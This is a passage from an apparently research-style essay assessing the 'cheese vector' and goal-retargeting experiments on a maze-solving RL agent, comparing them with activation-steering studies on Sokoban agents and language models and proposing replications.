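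The network's critic, which estimates future reward, could provide more evidence. If an edit to channel 55 creates a false belief that cheese is somewhere, the estimate should rise as the mouse approaches that place, but it should not rise this way if the edit affects only the choice of moves. Mini had worked on how often the network's policy and critic agree, but the team's post and paper do not report the critic's estimates under the edits.

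### Subtracting the vector layer by layer

Subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn could also help distinguish the two interpretations. The reader who suggested trying other layers expected the subtraction to stop working at the layer where the agent starts to plan its moves.

Subtraction is bound to work in the earliest layers. The first convolution only multiplies and adds, so the cheese contributes the same amount to its output wherever the mouse is, and subtracting that amount gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Later layers combine information from larger areas, but if the mouse and the cheese are far enough apart for subtraction to be exact at the middle layer, it is also exact at every earlier layer.

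Subtracting the cheese vector at the final outputs, however, should usually fail. There, the vector is only the difference that the cheese makes to the mouse's first move. If the cheese makes the mouse more likely to step right at the start, subtracting the vector makes it less likely to step right at every position, including forks where the cheese is up.

The question is therefore where between these layers the subtraction stops working, and each answer would suggest something different:

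| Last layer where subtraction works | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| At or just after the middle layer | The team edited something close to a picture of the maze, as the belief reading holds |
| Near the last convolutional layer | A record of the cheese's place survives until shortly before the network chooses a move |
| Before the middle layer | This would contradict the team's main result, so the measurement would need checking |

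Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest thing is Turner's recollection that only the middle layer gave good results. This can't be right for the early layers if a good result means that the agent ignores the cheese, though an edit that merely erased the cheese may not have seemed interesting. The recollection is plausible for the later layers, where it fits the 2024 measurements in wall-free mazes.

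Even a careful version of the test would not show exactly where planning starts. Subtraction fails once the cheese's contribution depends on the mouse's position, which could happen because a layer computes a belief as simple as "the cheese is close to the mouse", with no plan involved. Subtraction could also still work in a layer that represents a desire for cheese, if that desire stayed the same wherever the mouse stood.

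A more informative test would check at each layer whether the vector still works after the cheese moves to a distant square. The middle-layer vector stops working when this happens. If a vector from some later layer reduced cheese-seeking wherever the cheese was, that layer would contain something more like a general desire for cheese. The same test could check for a general tendency to go to the corner, which one reader expected to find later in the network than information about paths. That reader also suggested checking which layers contain information such as the distance to the furthest reachable square in the top-right. This would take little effort and help show where to look.

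### Three meanings of "retargetable"

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are "retargetable". This could mean that an edit can send the agent to another place, make it pursue another kind of object, or give it any aim the researchers choose.

The evidence supports only the first of these for the maze agent. Setting one activation often sends the mouse to a chosen region, though less reliably when the region is far from the mouse's usual route to the top right. The paper says the edit only partially retargets the policy.

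The maze game can't show whether the agent would pursue another kind of object, because cheese is the only object in it. The Heist agent is better evidence, since adding a constant to one layer made it go to the green key first instead of the blue one. But the agent had learned to collect both keys in training, so the edit only changed which existing target it pursued first. The edit may also have worked by changing what the agent believed. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* explains the edit as making the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. An agent that believed the blue key was gone would go for the green key even if its preferences hadn't changed.

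No experiment has given either agent an arbitrary aim, such as staying as far as possible from the cheese or visiting every dead end. A high value in a cheese-tracking channel can mark a place to go, but it can't encode an instruction like "avoid" or "visit each of these once". A researcher could perhaps lead the mouse around the maze by moving the mark from one dead end to the next, but the researcher would be keeping track of the aim while the network only went to the latest mark.

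### Does the network search for a route?

Retargeting does not by itself show that the network searches for a route to whatever place the channels mark. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes plans from search algorithms. A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, while a search algorithm considers many plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the one it rates best.

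The maze experiments don't show that the network does either. A mouse can head for a marked place without comparing any plans. For example, a signal could spread from the mark along the open corridors, and the mouse could move towards the side where the signal is strongest. One reader who made forecasts before the results expected something like this, combined with rules of thumb such as going to the top-right first. The network also doesn't need to compare routes to the same target, because only one direct route joins any two squares.

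The network's size limits what it could do with the mark. After the middle layer, seven convolutional layers remain, and each passes information only one position further. Three work on a 16×16 grid, where a position covers about 1.6 maze squares, and four on an 8×8 grid, where it covers about 3.1. These layers and the pooling step between them can carry the mark's influence about 19 squares in a straight line. A winding route in a large maze can be much longer, so the layers can't trace every route one step at a time.

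This doesn't rule out search. Earlier layers may already have computed which corridors connect, and the dense layers at the end combine all positions at once. But any search would have to fit in a small, fixed number of operations, and without memory the network couldn't continue it on the next step.

There is little evidence of plans either. The direction channels that Betley found have high values around the mouse, so they seem to signal only its next move. Activations that marked later moves along the route would be better evidence of a plan, especially if editing them changed those moves.

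## How far the findings carry beyond this network

Adding and subtracting activations might steer other networks too, and those networks might also represent their goals as network 5 does, with a handful of channels that mark where the target is. Successful steering is not evidence that a network has such channels, because an edit can push a network towards a behaviour without resembling anything the network computes when it behaves that way unaided. In the Heist agent, for example, a constant offset changed the target even though the later layers seemed to have no separate channels for each target.

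### The value-editing conjecture

Turner's team extended its claims to language models in its first post about the maze agent. The team's "algebraic value-editing conjecture" is that simple arithmetic on activations can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining. To make a model nicer, for example, researchers would run it on some prompts that lead to nice answers and others that don't, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add this "niceness vector" to the model's activations in later forward passes.

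Turner recorded credences for the narrower claim that such edits can quickly remove or change an influence on a language model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice. The credence started at 60%, fell to 35% on 4 March 2023 after several other vectors had failed in the maze, and rose to 65% five days later, after new results and after Turner had learned of related work. Since the maze was never the only evidence, and Turner had taken the idea for the cheese vector from research on language models, this is not a clean case of a small network predicting what happens in a large one.

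Readers could also forecast whether the team would judge that at least one vector worked in a language model, which was the easiest question. Harder questions were whether edits would work better in larger models, whether they would work in combination, and whether they would substantially damage the model's abilities.

The first working vectors came later in 2023, when Turner and others steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model with about 1.5 billion weights, by adding the difference between its activations on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". By 2024, Turner thought the conjecture seemed true. The narrower claim is clearly true. Determining whether the edits are "deep", and what else they change, requires the kind of measurement that came later.

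### How reliably steering works in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. If *h* is this list at one layer, the standard edit is

*h*′ = *h* + α(*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>),

where *m*<sub>+</sub> is the average over examples that show a behaviour and *m*<sub>−</sub> the average over examples that don't. The cheese vector is the special case with one example of each.

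Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a now old model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average, but their effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. They were more reliable when the individual activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions.

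The cheese vector also depends on this kind of consistency, which the convolutions help provide. Nothing comparable ensures that "being agreeable" contributes the same activations in every conversation.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured what else changes when researchers steer a behaviour. They built vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), applied each at five strengths, and had another language model score the answers for all 67 behaviours. In the two Gemma models, 52 of the vectors reliably moved the behaviour they were built for in the intended direction, and in Qwen 47 did.

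Depending on the model, 33–50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a side effect, or roughly 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. Some pairs of behaviours affected each other in opposite directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

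The cheese vector seemed to have far fewer side effects, since it barely changed the probability of moves that led to neither the cheese nor the corner. But the mouse can only move or stand still, so the edit could affect little else.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether steering works better than asking the model. It compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 500 concepts for the model to express. The table gives results for the smaller model on 50 concepts. The first three columns are changes on scales from 0 to 2, measured in English. The last is the share of the overall improvement that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

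| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance to the request lost | Fluency lost | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |

The difference of averages, the method most similar to the cheese vector, did worse than the prompt in every column. In both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without larger side effects overall.

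This comparison may somewhat understate how well the difference of averages can work. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, whereas Turner tried every layer before choosing one for the cheese vector. Ong and colleagues note that the choice of layer matters a great deal, so a search over layers might have narrowed the gap.

A-PSR comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which is more favourable to steering. The study found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and hardly affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to imitate. Heyman and Vandeputte trained A-PSR to reproduce this pattern, and it compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. In the table, A-PSR also expresses concepts more strongly than the prompt, but it reduces relevance by over four times as much.

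The maze agent takes no instructions, so the closest equivalent to a prompt is a change to the image it sees. Here too, changing the input worked better than editing activations, since real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit that marked the same square.

The language models in these evaluations have between 2 and 12 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models. At the strength Yang and colleagues selected for it, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The evaluations give little sign of what happens at larger scale, so Turner's question about larger models is still open. Turner's question about damage has a fairly clear answer for models of this size, since stronger steering usually does more damage.

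### When steering works without copying the network's own state

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) directly tests whether a successful edit recreates something the model naturally uses.

Researchers trained a language model to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves and write the state down after each move. They then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that record, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for comparable random edits. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just forced one answer.

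They then examined ordinary steering on two tasks, putting words into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. The results suggest that the steering vector does not work by recreating the model's usual state for the task. If it did, copying the real activations from a successful run into the same layer should also work, and so should a vector of about the same size as the natural difference, but neither did. Copying the activations at that one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying them at that layer and all later ones. The vectors that did work were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama.

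Shih and colleagues used only two pairs of model and task, with 64 test prompts each, and picked settings where steering worked well. They also edited a single token, though the natural state could be spread over several tokens. The experiment shows that steering can succeed without copying a natural state, but not how often this happens.

The maze edits differ in how well they meet the same test. Resampling inserts values that the network computed itself, and subtracting the cheese vector produces approximations of such values. The single-activation edit uses a value far outside channel 55's natural range, so it is weaker evidence about how the network normally represents its target than the milder edit to all eleven channels.

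Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well. The vectors can't all be the model's own representation of that behaviour, which is another reason not to assume that a vector is that representation just because it works.

### Edits to other game-playing agents

Hilton and colleagues' 2020 edits to a CoinRun agent are stronger than the cheese vector in that they could hide moving objects, such as buzzsaws. The researchers first broke the network's activations down into a few interpretable features. The cheese vector is tied to one spot in the image, so an edit like it would soon stop hiding a buzzsaw. Realizing this lowered Turner's credence that simple vector arithmetic would match the buzzsaw edit from 70% to 40%, though it later recovered to 60%.

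In the grid world where Poupart and colleagues found that difference vectors failed, the unedited policy took the top route with a probability of 0.43, and a vector meant to favour that route changed this to 0.41. They then built a vector from gradients, which measure how a small change to each activation would alter the probability of a chosen move. This vector raised the probability of taking the top route to 0.82, close to the 0.86 they got by training the network further.

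The same method is relevant to Turner's question about combining edits. Poupart and colleagues made three vectors for a chess-playing network, one each for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles for each vector. Applying several vectors at once improved the network on every type of puzzle by at least one and a half times as much as applying that type's own vector alone. Some of this may be general improvement at tactics, since all three vectors push the network towards finding the right move in a puzzle. Still, the result shows that edits can combine without cancelling in a network quite unlike the maze agent.

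None of this shows whether other agents represent goals as network 5 does. The closest comparisons come from Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has memory and sees the whole 8×8 board. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Each possible answer, such as "from the left" or "never", corresponds to a vector that they could add to the activations at that square.

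The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the unedited agent takes, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. In the last of the agent's three main layers, edits succeeded in 98.8% of levels when they concerned the agent's own path and 80.6% when they concerned a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The 27.8% average has a standard deviation of 38 points across five random sets, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent quite often.

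Taufeeque and colleagues found that single channels represent the plans, much as Turner and Grietzer found single channels that represent the cheese's location. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a particular direction. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. The researchers think the second figure is lower because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Their description also held, at least in outline, in four other networks trained separately.

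Like the maze agent, the Sokoban agents have an editable map whose positions match the board. But these edits change the agent's route without changing its goal, since it still puts boxes on targets. A group of eight channels that mark objects, mostly the targets, is a closer counterpart to the maze agent's cheese-tracking channels. The main intervention test doesn't include these channels, so it doesn't show whether adding a false target to them would attract a box.

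There is even less evidence about goals in language models. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, encodes its own rough location and the goal's when it navigates a grid. Before the model reasons in writing, its activations also contain information about longer plans; afterwards, that information is more about the next move. This shows that a map can form in a network that isn't convolutional. But probes only detect information, and a model may encode the goal's location without using that encoding to choose its moves.

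### Why this network may be unusually easy to redirect

The maze agent's target is a location, so one high activation at one position is enough to specify it, and moving that activation changes the target. Niceness and honesty don't correspond to positions, so changing them requires finding a direction among thousands of activations, and that direction may also affect thoroughness or caution.

Convolutions make it easy to find which activations to edit for a given square of the maze. They also give an edit that works in one part of the maze a good chance of working in another. In a fully connected network, activations may not correspond to particular squares. In a language model, positions follow the order of the text, so two neighbouring squares of a grid may be many tokens apart.

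The agent's view of the entire maze also matters. Information about the walls and the false mark reaches the later layers together, so the network has enough information to head for the mark immediately. An agent with a narrow view would have to explore or rely on memory, and might have no route to a target it had never seen. The CoinRun results suggest that hiding an object can also work when objects move, but hiding an object is easier than giving the agent a new destination.

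The lack of memory also helps, because the mouse can't learn to ignore a false signal. But the Sokoban results show that this kind of edit can also work on an agent with memory. Bush and colleagues had to add the "never" vectors at every step, though they could stop adding the direction vector once the agent had passed the square.

Finally, training rewarded the agent for reaching only one object, so its network, unlike the Heist agent's, never had to distinguish one target from another.

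Editing a map also works on Sokoban agents, which have memory and deal with several boxes and targets, so the method doesn't require a single object or an agent without memory. But these agents still share the maze network's spatial plans, convolutions and full view of the board. An agent with none of these would be a much harder test.

### What small networks are good for

The best argument for studying small networks is that researchers can check an explanation against the whole mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network's main layers and could label all but 21. They also read the weights between the channels and found filters that extend a planned path one square at a time, and others that make competing paths suppress each other. An explanation at this level applies to every input, whereas many explanations of large language models hold only for the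 prompt researchers tested.

It also led to the prediction that, if those filters build the plan, strengthening them should help the network sustain longer paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied them by 1.4, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. Merely finding a vector that changed the agent's behaviour would have given them no reason to try this.

Controls are also easy to run on mazes. The maze team could test an edit on every square of a hundred mazes and compare it with the same maze without cheese, whereas nobody can produce the same conversation with only the niceness removed. Turner could also record a forecast about fourteen other networks, then check it by running the same code. An advantage of studying small networks is that wrong claims are easy to disprove, which is often not true of larger, more realistic systems.

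The tasks that are easiest to inspect may be the least like the tasks that matter. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of neural networks come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and work on how language-model agents make decisions has been limited to toy environments or static settings. The causes of agents' failures in realistic environments are still largely unknown. Researchers also choose small tasks partly because they expect to find a clear explanation, so finding one is poor evidence about how often networks in general have clear explanations.

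The Heist agent strengthens this objection. It plays a game from the same collection and uses a smaller, related network, yet its later layers lacked the maze agent's clear channels for single targets. If the result doesn't carry over to such a similar agent, there is little reason to assume it carries over to a language model, which differs much more.

Steering in language models doesn't justify generalizing from the maze network either. Researchers can test steering on those models directly, and its success doesn't show how they represent goals. Small networks are useful for showing that a mechanism is possible and for finding faults in a method before anyone relies on it. They can also suggest hypotheses about what is typical of larger networks, but researchers still have to test those hypotheses on the larger networks.

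### Replications that would help most

The easiest gap to close is within the maze game. Turner repeated the cheese vector experiment on the other networks, but not the work on cheese-tracking channels. Trim and Grayston saw no channel that responded only to cheese in the second-block layer they examined. Researchers could look for such channels in all fifteen networks, and in several new ones trained with network 5's recipe, using a numerical criterion fixed in advance. If the channels are rare even in these networks, the claim about how goals are represented outside the maze game loses most of its support.

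The next step would be to test agents that differ from network 5 in one respect at a time: a view of only the nearby squares, a memory, a second rewarded object, or a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) instead of a convolutional network. Researchers should try the same edits on each agent, both at sizes that occur naturally in its activations and at much larger ones. If an edit works only when it is far larger than anything the network produces, that would be evidence that the technique carries over, but not that the agents share a representation.

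The most informative experiment would use a language model that navigates a grid, such as the one Arghal and colleagues studied. Researchers would change the model's internal record of the goal's location without changing the text, and test whether the model moves to the new location from different starting points and around different walls. They could then repeat this with a goal that isn't a place, such as fetching one kind of object instead of another.
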